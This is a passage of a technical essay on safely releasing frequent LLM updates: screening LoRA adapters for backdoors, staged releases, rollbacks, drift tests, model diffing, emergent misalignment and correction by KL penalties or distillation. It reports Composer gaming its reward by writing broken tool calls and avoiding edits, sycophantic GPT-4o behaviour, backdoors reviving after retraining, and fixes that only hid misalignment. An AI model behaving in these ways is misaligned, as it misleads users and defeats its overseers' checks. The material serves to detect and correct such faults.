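A developer can check an adapter by comparing the adapted model with the trusted base. The defence in *LoRA-Patch* (2026) measures how far an adapter shifts the model's refusal direction, a pattern in its activations linked to declining requests. A harmless adapter should leave this pattern mostly intact, so a large shift is a warning that the adapter may have weakened the model's safeguards or may contain a backdoor. The developer can measure the shift without knowing what triggers the backdoor. But an adapter could also change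 refusals for a legitimate reason, so a shift alone doesn't prove tampering.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes another approach, which is to look for statistical signs of a backdoor in an adapter's weights. A site could use it to screen uploaded adapters without running them. However, earlier research found that attackers can make backdoors harder to detect in the weights.

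Cleaning a suspicious adapter is less reliable than removing it. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), editing the adapter's weights took 4.8 seconds and disabled the backdoor in every test, but the backdoor worked every time after one further pass of training designed to test whether it could return. Retraining the adapter on clean data held up better. The backdoor stayed inactive after one pass of this test training, but worked in 42% to 67% of tests after two. A filter on the model's output caught 144 of 145 harmful outputs, but it looked for dangerous computer commands and would not recognise, for example, manipulative advice written in ordinary language.

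A developer that has kept the adapter separate can delete it and train a replacement on data it has checked. This removes the backdoor completely, provided that the base is clean and the new data does not contain the same poison. If the developer has merged the adapter into the base weights, it needs the stored copy of version 0 to start again.

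## Releasing frequent updates and going back when one fails

An update can be an adapter or a complete new set of weights. Either way, the developer has to decide whether to release it to users and be able to reverse that decision. In the running example, this decision comes up 4.8 times a day, so software has to make most of the decisions, and people have to choose which ones to make themselves.

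### From candidate to deployed model

Suppose version 144 is answering users and the training system has just produced version 145. The developer could handle it like this:

| Step | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A program compares version 145 with version 144 and with version 0 | The program, using limits that staff set in advance |
| Limited release | Version 145 answers 1% of requests for a few hours | Monitoring software or the on-call engineer can stop it |
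| Promotion | Version 145 replaces version 144 on every server | The release program, unless the engineer objects |
| Archiving | Version 144 goes into write-once storage with its hash, test results and settings | A standing rule |
| Rollback | Version 144 returns to the servers | Monitoring software for obvious faults, the engineer for the rest |
| New reference | A formally evaluated version joins version 0 in the vault | Two authorized people, on a separate schedule |

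Cursor's cycle for Composer completes the same steps in about five hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into reward signals, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if the results show no significant decline. Jackson and colleagues don't define a significant decline or say who gives final approval.

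The updates are frequent because training works best when the feedback is on the same version that the developer is training. Feedback on an older version adds noise and makes the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that has stopped being useful. In August 2026, when Composer 2.5 was its current model, Cursor still said it was producing several new checkpoints a day.

The main test is CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that each test during training runs on a fixed version of the company's servers and editing program, so that a change in that software isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

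A developer can also test a candidate model on real conversations with its predecessor. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. In earlier research, this method had predicted whether a kind of behaviour would become much more common. OpenAI warns that the mix of conversations changes over time and that the full context of the original request is hard to recreate.

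The limited release finds faults that nobody thought to test for, but it takes time. Suppose a new fault affects one request in 10,000 and the service handles a million requests an hour. At 1% of traffic, version 145 handles 10,000 requests an hour, so it needs about three hours for a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. About three requests would hit the fault in that time, compared with 300 in a full release. But three hours is most of the release cycle, and someone still has to recognise the fault when it appears.

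Changing versions in the middle of a conversation causes a smaller problem. If version 144 writes the first half of an answer and version 145 the second half, an auditor can't reproduce the answer with either. *Adaptive Domain Models* (Haynes, 2026) proposes a "warm rotation" that keeps each request on one consistent model and state, and ties a candidate's weights to the evidence that justified accepting them. Experiments are planned, but there are no results yet. A simpler rule is to let each server finish its current answers before it loads the new version.

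Archiving may need much less storage than the 3,500 TB a year in the running example. While training Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights, Cursor sent its other data centres only the differences between successive sets of weights. These compressed to "a handful of gigabytes", even though training could change every weight. At 5 GB per release, a year of differences would take about 8.8 TB. Saving a complete version each month, so that losing one file doesn't make all later versions unrecoverable, would add 24 TB. However, Cursor's figure is for a single training step, and a release may combine several, so the differences between releases may be larger.

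People can keep the right to refuse a release even if they rarely use it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A company can debate a major release for weeks, but it can't do that for each of the 1,750 updates a year that a five-hour schedule produces. On that schedule, staff mostly exercise judgement when they set the limits.

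### Promotion to the vault is a separate decision

The developer needs different evidence to replace the deployed model than to replace the reference copy. A new deployed version has to be good enough for the next five hours, and the developer can withdraw it. A new reference becomes the standard for judging later versions, possibly for months, so a mistake in it affects all of those judgements.

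The easiest way to lose this distinction is to have a script copy every successful release into the vault as the new reference. Comparing version 145 with the reference would then mean comparing it with version 144, and the developer would have two tests with different names that both miss gradual change.

### What Cursor measured

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5 with users in Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

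These are the company's own figures, and nobody outside seems to have checked them. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the margin of error or the length of the test. They also don't say how many five-hour updates the improvement took, so readers can't tell from the figures whether a typical update helps. The method plausibly works, since Cursor has kept using it, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

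The same post gives more detail about what went wrong. Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to write invalid calls to avoid a penalty when it was likely to fail a task.

Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding. A real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while a broken call earns 0. The broken call is better whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then lose 1 point, so trying would always be at least as good.

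In the other exploit, Composer avoided penalties by asking questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward pushed the model back towards editing, and its editing rate would have kept falling steeply if staff had not been tracking it.

Composer 2's later tests include one for "eager editing", which checks that the model leaves code alone when a user only asks a question. A model that had stopped editing altogether would do very well on this test, so the developer needs the program to stop a release if the editing rate moves too far from the reference model's in either direction.

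Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to get away with when a model serves real users than when it does simulated tasks. A model that cheats on a benchmark just gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will complain, and each complaint helps the company repair the reward. The argument depends on users disliking the behaviour, which is likely for code that doesn't run but much less likely for flattery. OpenAI's experience with flattery in GPT-4o is a clear counterexample.

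### How small losses add up

In the earlier drift example, each update loses 0.1 percentage points, so the month's 144 updates lose 14.4 points. A test that allows a loss of up to 0.5 points never rejects an update if it compares each one only with its predecessor, but it rejects the sixth if it compares each one with version 0.

That assumes perfect measurement. Suppose the release test has 1,000 tasks and the model gets 70% of them right. Chance alone gives each score a typical error of

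√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 points,

and the difference between two separate scores has a typical error of about 2.05 points. With a limit of 0.5 points, the test would reject an unchanged model about 40% of the time. That makes 58 false alarms a month. If each takes an engineer three hours to investigate, they add up to 174 hours, roughly one person's full working month. In practice the staff would start ignoring the alarms long before that.

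The developer can set a wider limit to get about one false alarm a month. This ruins the comparison with the previous version, which could then miss a loss of several points in one step. The comparison with version 0 still works, only more slowly:

| Tasks in the test | Limit for about one false alarm a month | When a loss of 0.1 points per update passes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | Update 51, after 10.6 days |
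| 10,000 | 1.6 points | Update 17, after 3.5 days |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | Update 6, after 30 hours |

Even the smallest test detects the drift within eleven days, by which time the model has lost about 5 points instead of 14.4. The developer can improve on these figures by giving both models the same tasks, which removes some of the chance differences. It can also average version 0's score over many runs, because a chance error in that score would distort every later comparison.

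A single overall score can hide a decline at one kind of task if the model improves at another. Separate scores would show the decline but bring back the false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 18% of unchanged versions would fail at least one, or 26 a month. One sensible compromise is to block releases automatically only for large losses and have someone review the smaller ones daily.

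Tests also change. The Cursor Research Team regularly replaces CursorBench's tasks with harder ones, and those in the benchmark's third version involve more than twice as many files and lines of code as those in the first. A score for version 0 of the model on the old tasks can't be compared with a score for version 144 on the new ones. If the developer has kept version 0's weights, it can run that version on the new tasks and compare the two.

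An alarm from the comparison with version 0 doesn't show which update caused the loss. If a single update caused all of it, the developer can find that update among the 144 in about eight tests by testing the middle version and halving the range each time. If every update contributed 0.1 points, going back one version recovers only 0.1 points, and the developer has to find the flaw in the training that all the updates share.

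OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless version of this. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. No test score collapsed and nothing pointed to a specific change. One goblin in an answer could be charming, so the habit became obvious only over several generations of models. OpenAI traces it to one of the many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour. Comparing counts of unusual words with those from a fixed older model would probably have revealed the habit earlier, though someone would have had to think of making that comparison.

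### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI published two explanations of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it released when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is longer and more specific about the causes and the tests.

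The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI had tested them separately and each had looked beneficial. It suspects that together they tipped the model into sycophancy. The company did test the combined model as well, but every stage had a gap:

- The automatic tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests for deployment measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, and their work had not yet become part of the release process.
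- The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress.
- The A/B test recorded ratings, preferences and usage. People who enjoy flattery will rate it well, so these figures made the update look better.
- Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

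OpenAI later called its decision to release the update "the wrong call". The model caused harm by validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, as well as by giving annoying praise.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt late that night because this was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's May account, this took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The last users lost the update about five days after the first users got it.

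Copying the weights was probably a small part of those 24 hours. In the running example, a group of servers can load a full version in 6.4 minutes. If the developer restores 100 groups in ten batches and monitors each batch for 20 minutes, the rollback takes about 4.4 hours. Keeping the previous version loaded on spare servers would save the loading time, but monitoring takes longer and is harder to skip.

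Releasing an update every five hours would have made the episode harder to handle. In two days of monitoring, the developer would have released about ten updates, all descended from the bad one and trained on feedback from people who liked it. Going back one version would have restored a model nearly as sycophantic as the current one. The developer would have needed archived weights from before the change and a record of when the change entered the training.

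Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. The company had barely announced this update because it seemed minor. It promised that future release notes would list known limitations, and that volunteers could try some updates early. Giving testers a veto is the most useful of these changes, but also the hardest to keep up if releases become more frequent, because no tester could spend a day chatting with each version at a rate of 4.8 versions a day.

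### More recent reversals

Just over a month later, OpenAI withdrew another model much faster. On 6 June 2025 it rolled back a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old, because automatic monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Software could detect this fault because the company was already counting flagged content.

The best-documented case from 2026 shows the limits of keeping old weights. For more than a month, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

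| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default amount of reasoning fell from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| A system prompt told the model to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

A hash of the weights would have matched throughout, and restoring an older checkpoint would not have fixed the problem. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problem at first. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

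The prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, staff removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company reversed the change immediately. It has since promised to run broad tests on every prompt change, and to use gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

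In a similar case in 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse between August and early September. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that early complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally lowered the Extended thinking setting of GPT-5.2 while changing two others, and restored it 25 days later. The archive should therefore hold the prompt, settings and software version along with each checkpoint, so that the developer can restore the whole combination or change one part at a time to find the cause of a problem.

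These cases also suggest how long to keep old versions. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse its longest-lasting mistake, a period that would cover 163 versions in the running example. A developer that deleted old versions after a week would have none left from before the fault.

Going back is not always the better choice. GPT-5.2 wrote less well than earlier models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in January 2026 that the company had "screwed that up". Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, and that Altman promised better writing in later versions. Returning to the old model would have given up the improvements in coding. Giving up such improvements is usually justified when a fault is dangerous or nobody knows its cause.

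### What going back leaves behind

Restoring version 144 changes the weights on the servers. Much of what the failed version affected stays as it was.

When updates are this frequent, the training system is the most urgent problem, because if it keeps training from version 145, the next release will contain the same fault five hours later. The developer has to reset training to an earlier checkpoint too. They also have to remove conversations with version 145 from the next update's training data, because the restored model may otherwise learn from the failed model's answers. Finally, they have to correct the faulty reward, or training will probably produce the same behaviour again.

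Users' stored conversations and memories remain after the developer restores an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes a model that personalises its answers using past chats. A restored model with this feature could read weeks of flattering replies and continue in the same style. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The developer can exclude conversations from the affected period, but users may want to keep things they saved in them. Servers must also discard any intermediate results that version 145 calculated for shared text.

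After a rollback, prompts and tools may no longer suit the older weights. OpenAI wrote its emergency prompt for the sycophantic model, and the restored model may not have needed it. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each new model because every model behaves slightly differently. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it removed canvas, a separate workspace for writing and code, and moved those functions into the chat. A developer that restored an older model after a change like this might also have to restore the tool that model used.

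If the server goes back from version 145 to version 144, an adapter trained on version 145 will still load without an error because it has the right shape. But its corrections were calculated for different weights, and nobody has tested the combination. The developer should record the hash of the intended base in each adapter's signed manifest and have the server refuse to load the adapter on any other base.

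Restoring an earlier version does not undo what the failed version did outside the service. If version 145 wrote faulty code, that code is still in customers' programs, and Cursor counts edits as successes when they stay there. An agent may have sent messages, spent money or deleted files. When OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, this did not reverse any impulsive decisions people had made after talking to the newer one. The developer can use its logs to find and warn the people affected, but only if they record which version produced each answer.

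Finally, an older version lacks the newer one's security fixes. Restoring version 0 because of drift would also remove the fix in version 61 that stopped the model from giving dangerous answers to a certain kind of request. A rollback attack exploits the same weakness, except that an attacker rather than the developer causes the old version to be restored. Before restoring an old version, the on-call engineer needs a list of the faults fixed since that version and a temporary protection for each, such as a filter on the answers. For most failures, this is another reason to go back as few versions as possible.

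### How often to renew the reference

A reference that never changes becomes less useful. After six months the deployed model may differ from version 0 in hundreds of intended ways, and every comparison will show those changes along with the faults. Restoring version 0 would remove features that users depend on and bring back old security problems, and the prompts, tools and software it needs may no longer be available. Companies retire models quickly. For example, OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, and existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones.

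Renewal has a cost that is easy to overlook, because it resets the measurement of drift to zero. Suppose the developer allows a loss of up to 2 points against the reference and renews the reference every month. The model could lose

12 × 2 = 24 points in a year

without breaking the rule. This is the problem with comparing each version only with the last, on a slower schedule. An attacker who slowly poisons the feedback would benefit too, since each renewal would make the changes so far part of the new standard.

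The developer can avoid most of this by adding references instead of replacing them. It would compare each candidate with the newest reference to find recent faults. Perhaps once a week, it would also compare a candidate with version 0, with a separate limit on the total loss. Twelve monthly references take up 24 TB. The storage is cheap, but each copy must be protected from theft, so it may be better to keep only version 0 and the last three or four.

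Formal evaluation limits how often the developer can renew the reference. If an evaluation takes two weeks and the developer submits version 144, the deployed model will be at version 211 when the results arrive. The new reference will then be 67 versions behind the deployed model, compared with 211 for the old one. Running one evaluation at a time, the developer could renew the reference at most 26 times a year, and each evaluation would need expert testers who can notice what the automatic tests miss.

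A monthly renewal seems reasonable for the running example, though no published experiment compares different intervals. The scheduled date should only start an evaluation, not guarantee a new reference. If version 144 does worse than version 0 and nobody can explain why, the developer should keep the old reference and look for the cause, even if that means skipping that month's renewal. Some events also justify an early renewal, such as a change of base model or a serious security fix that makes the current reference unsafe to restore.

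## Comparing an updated model with the reference and correcting its drift

If version 144 does worse than version 0, the developer has to find out what changed before it can repair the model. It can compare the two models' answers, weights or activations. Researchers call this model diffing. Each comparison picks up changes that the others miss, and in all three, the size of a difference is not a reliable guide to how serious it is.

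### Answers to the same prompts

Suppose the developer sends both models the same harmful requests. Version 0 refuses 98% of them and version 144 refuses 90%. The refusal rate has fallen by only 8 points, but harmful answers have increased fivefold, from 2% to 10% of requests. A fall from 58% to 50% is also 8 points, but it increases harmful answers by only about a fifth.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes account of this. It measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

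KL(updated ‖ reference) = sum over all outcomes of updated probability × ln(updated probability ÷ reference probability)

Here there are two outcomes, refusing and answering:

0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.98) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.02) ≈ −0.077 + 0.161 = 0.084 nats.

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The fall from 58% to 50% is only 0.013 nats, and two models that behave identically score 0. The order of the models matters, as swapping them in the first example gives 0.051 nats instead of 0.084.

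Developers often calculate the divergence for each token instead of for whole answers. A model that starts its replies with "Certainly" instead of "Sure" then shows a large divergence at the first word, though the meaning is the same. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most and found mainly differences in formatting. They also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Google hadn't documented this change, but it seems harmless.

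The same researchers examined a small Qwen model that others had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, an obvious change. The difference in harmful advice was much rarer, showing up in only 17 of the 500 test conversations (3.4%).

### How many prompts a comparison needs

The number of prompts depends mostly on how small a change the developer wants to detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, each model needs about

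n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts, where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. About 135 prompts are enough to detect a fall from 98% to 90%. For a fall from 98% to 97%, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800 prompts per model.

The one-point increase matters because it means 50% more harmful answers. The prompts also have to be independent. Ten answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so they provide much less evidence than one answer to each of ten prompts.

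The formula assumes that each model gets its own prompts. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because the developer can concentrate on the cases where the models disagree. If they disagree on 3% of prompts, a total of about 2,350 prompts is enough to detect the one-point fall.

### Looking for changes nobody expected

A refusal test can only find changes in refusals. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for other changes too. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models that wrote them differ. A second language model then receives new answers, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. The researchers keep only the descriptions that pass a statistical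 test, set so that about 5% of those they keep should be false.

Pope and colleagues tried this on a model instructed to adopt 36 different personas, one at a time. In every run, at least one description identified the persona from answers on unrelated subjects. However, the number of differences the method finds isn't a good measure of how much a model has changed. With one set of prompts, they confirmed 108 of 135 descriptions for a model retrained to reason and 41 for a model with edited facts. With another set, they confirmed more for the model with edited facts, about 37 out of 50, compared with about 25 out of 50 for the reasoning model.

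Some changes never appear in the answers. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model that others had trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither of their two methods found this assumption, because few of the 1,000 ordinary prompts could elicit it.

The scores that a model gives to possible tokens before it chooses one can reveal more. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and subtract:

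difference = updated model's score − reference model's score

One method is to record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then count which tokens appear most often. The count includes words that rose from extremely unlikely to very unlikely, even if they never appear in an answer.

They tested the method on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI training rewards answers, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. The top results pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. They included the word "chocolate", though a person would still have to work out what it meant.

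The method needs only about 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each, so the developer in the running example could run it on every release. The two models must split text into the same tokens, as versions that share a base model normally do.

### Distance between weights

Comparing weights requires no prompts, so the result doesn't depend on anyone guessing where to look. The usual measure is

distance = √(sum of (updated weight − reference weight)² over all weights)

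If an update moves each of the trillion weights by 0.001, the distance from the reference is √(10¹² × 0.000001) = 1,000. In the earlier flipped-bit example, a single weight jumped from 0.01 to about 655, a distance of about 655. The updated model is farther from the reference, but the flipped bit may do much more damage.

The distance between the updated weights and the reference weights can grow while the model's behavior stays the same. In many networks, a developer can double the weights leading into part of a layer and halve the weights leading out of it without changing any answer.

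The measure is still useful for noticing an unusual update, such as one ten times as large as its predecessors or one that altered a layer the developer meant to leave alone. The direction of the change may be more informative than its size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes work by Fierro and Roger (2025), who checked whether an update pointed in the same direction as one known to make a model misbehave. Their check detected the problem during training without any test questions, but only in models with about 7 billion weights.

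The results in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) are less encouraging. The researchers tracked adapter weights through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training. Sudden shifts that earlier researchers had linked to bad behaviour did not consistently coincide with it.

### Differences in activations

To compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes, the developer runs the same text through both models and subtracts one model's activations from the other's at the same layer and position. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged these differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They then identified the tokens that the average difference most resembled. They also amplified the difference and added it back to the model to see what the model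 would write. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes produced words about cakes and cooking.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The success rate for specific details was 30% with the results and 1% without them.

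These models were easy cases because each had trained on a single subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's results became poor. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, although it changes the model's behaviour enormously. When the researchers compared a pretrained base model with one that had gone through both chat training and training on the cake facts, the agent still detected the cake facts, so the minor change left the stronger trace.

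The developer in the running example trains on varied conversations from many users, which is closer to the mixed case. Diff Mining should work better here than the activation method. Kocher and colleagues compared the two at several mixtures, including one with twice as much ordinary text as special training text, and Diff Mining did better at all of them.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) try to make activation differences easier to interpret by using a model that turns activations into written descriptions. For most of the models trained to hide a secret word, the description contained the word. The tool also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was made for, though noticeably less well for the largest, which had 70 billion weights. It was worse than the best existing methods at detecting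 harmful behaviour that had spread beyond the training subject.

A crosscoder instead learns a shared dictionary of activation patterns for both models, which researchers can search for entries that only one model uses. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to small changes between models and found the patterns responsible for the new behaviour in ten test models, the largest with 9 billion weights. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences come from the way the dictionary was trained. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends the method to models with different designs, recommends it as a first step whose results other tests must confirm.

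### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can damage behaviour unrelated to its purpose. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) credits Qi and colleagues (2023), among others, with the early finding that fine-tuning makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training dataset is small or harmless.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. They called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in a model trained on secure code.

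The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Later researchers have reproduced the effect at very different rates. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the original recipe on a Qwen programming model with 32 billion weights and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% in the original study. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports subjects and found rates of 27% to 35% on 168 prompts from other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Dickson (2025), who found a rate well under 1%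 in open models.

In one of the larger replications, Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds for each, and had every resulting model complete 240 sentences three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

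The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Only two of the 12 open models showed it with both seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. A trillion-weight model may therefore be more at risk than the small models used in most experiments, although two cases are weak evidence.

Domingues and colleagues argue that a single misalignment rate leaves out too much. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. For most of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no effect. A developer can use the same design to learn whether the content of its new data caused a change or whether any further training would have done so.

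The known triggers they list also include training that rewards cheating on harmless tasks. A developer that finds an exploit like Composer's broken tool calls should therefore correct the reward and also test the model on unrelated subjects.

Stopping training early is one way to avoid the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and its behaviour deteriorated after that. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept an average of 93% of the task, and 75% in the worst case. A checkpoint counted as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the model trained on secure code. With 240 prompts, this test could easily miss a small increase in harmful answers.

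### Penalising divergence during training

A developer can also discourage drift while it trains. Instead of maximising the reward alone, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(updated ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a change that costs 0.084 nats is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.084. The reference here should be a fixed version. A penalty measured against the previous release would let the model move a little further each time.

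If training finds the best possible trade-off, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

reference probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose version 0 solves a certain programming problem 10% of the time and gives a harmful answer to a certain request 2% of the time. A flawed reward gives 1 point for either the correct solution or the harmful answer, and 0 for anything else.

| Strength of penalty (β) | Correct solution | Harmful answer |
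|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 23% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 75% |

Because the formula treats every departure from the reference alike, a strong penalty prevents most of the learning along with most of the harm, and a weak one allows both. The developer can do better by using different strengths for different prompts, though this requires sorting the prompts first. With β at 0.2 for programming and 1 for harmful requests, the model would solve the problem 94% of the time and give the harmful answer 5% of the time.

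Sorting also keeps divergence on rare requests from being diluted in the average. If harmful requests make up 1% of the training conversations, a divergence of 0.084 nats on them adds only 0.00084 nats to the average, and almost any gain elsewhere will outweigh it.

Restrictions of this kind have reduced emergent misalignment without eliminating it, according to the research that Domingues and colleagues review. Some remedies only hid the misalignment, so the models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when something in the conversation triggered the old behaviour. After a correction, the developer should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the data that caused the misalignment.

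### Distillation from an earlier version

Once a model has lost an ability, an earlier version can teach it again. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from an AI company that provides training tools, describes a method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token:

score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

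Suppose version 144 gave a token a probability of 50% and version 0 would have given it 5%. The score is then ln(0.05 ÷ 0.50), or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. Averaged over the student's answers, the score is the negative KL divergence. The method is therefore closely related to the penalty, but its only aim is to match the reference.

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. It started with Qwen3-8B, which follows instructions well but had never seen them.

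| Stage of training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone nearly halved the model's score for following instructions. Mixing in chat data prevented most of that loss, but the model learned less from the documents. Distillation on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents then recovered four of the remaining six points.

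The final model scored two points lower on the documents than the model trained only on them, which is a small loss. Its knowledge score rose from 36% to 41% during distillation, and Thinking Machines thinks the improved chat skills helped. These results come from one fairly small model and are reported without margins of error. They also don't show whether distillation could have restored the model that had fallen to 45%.

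Saved answers from the reference can't replace its weights. When Thinking Machines trained a larger Qwen model on its own answers, the model became worse at following instructions at every practical training speed. Distillation requires running version 0 as the teacher, because it has to score whatever the student has just written. For the example model, this means loading another 2 TB during training, though scoring a finished answer takes much less computation than writing one.

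Thinking Machines suggests alternating between training the model on new data and distilling from its earlier version. The developer controls which earlier behaviors are restored by choosing the prompts used for distillation. If those prompts include questions about a programming library that changed last month, the model will relearn the old commands.

### Blending old and new weights

Interpolation needs no training at all. The developer takes a weighted average of the two models:

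blended weight = reference weight + α × (updated weight − reference weight)

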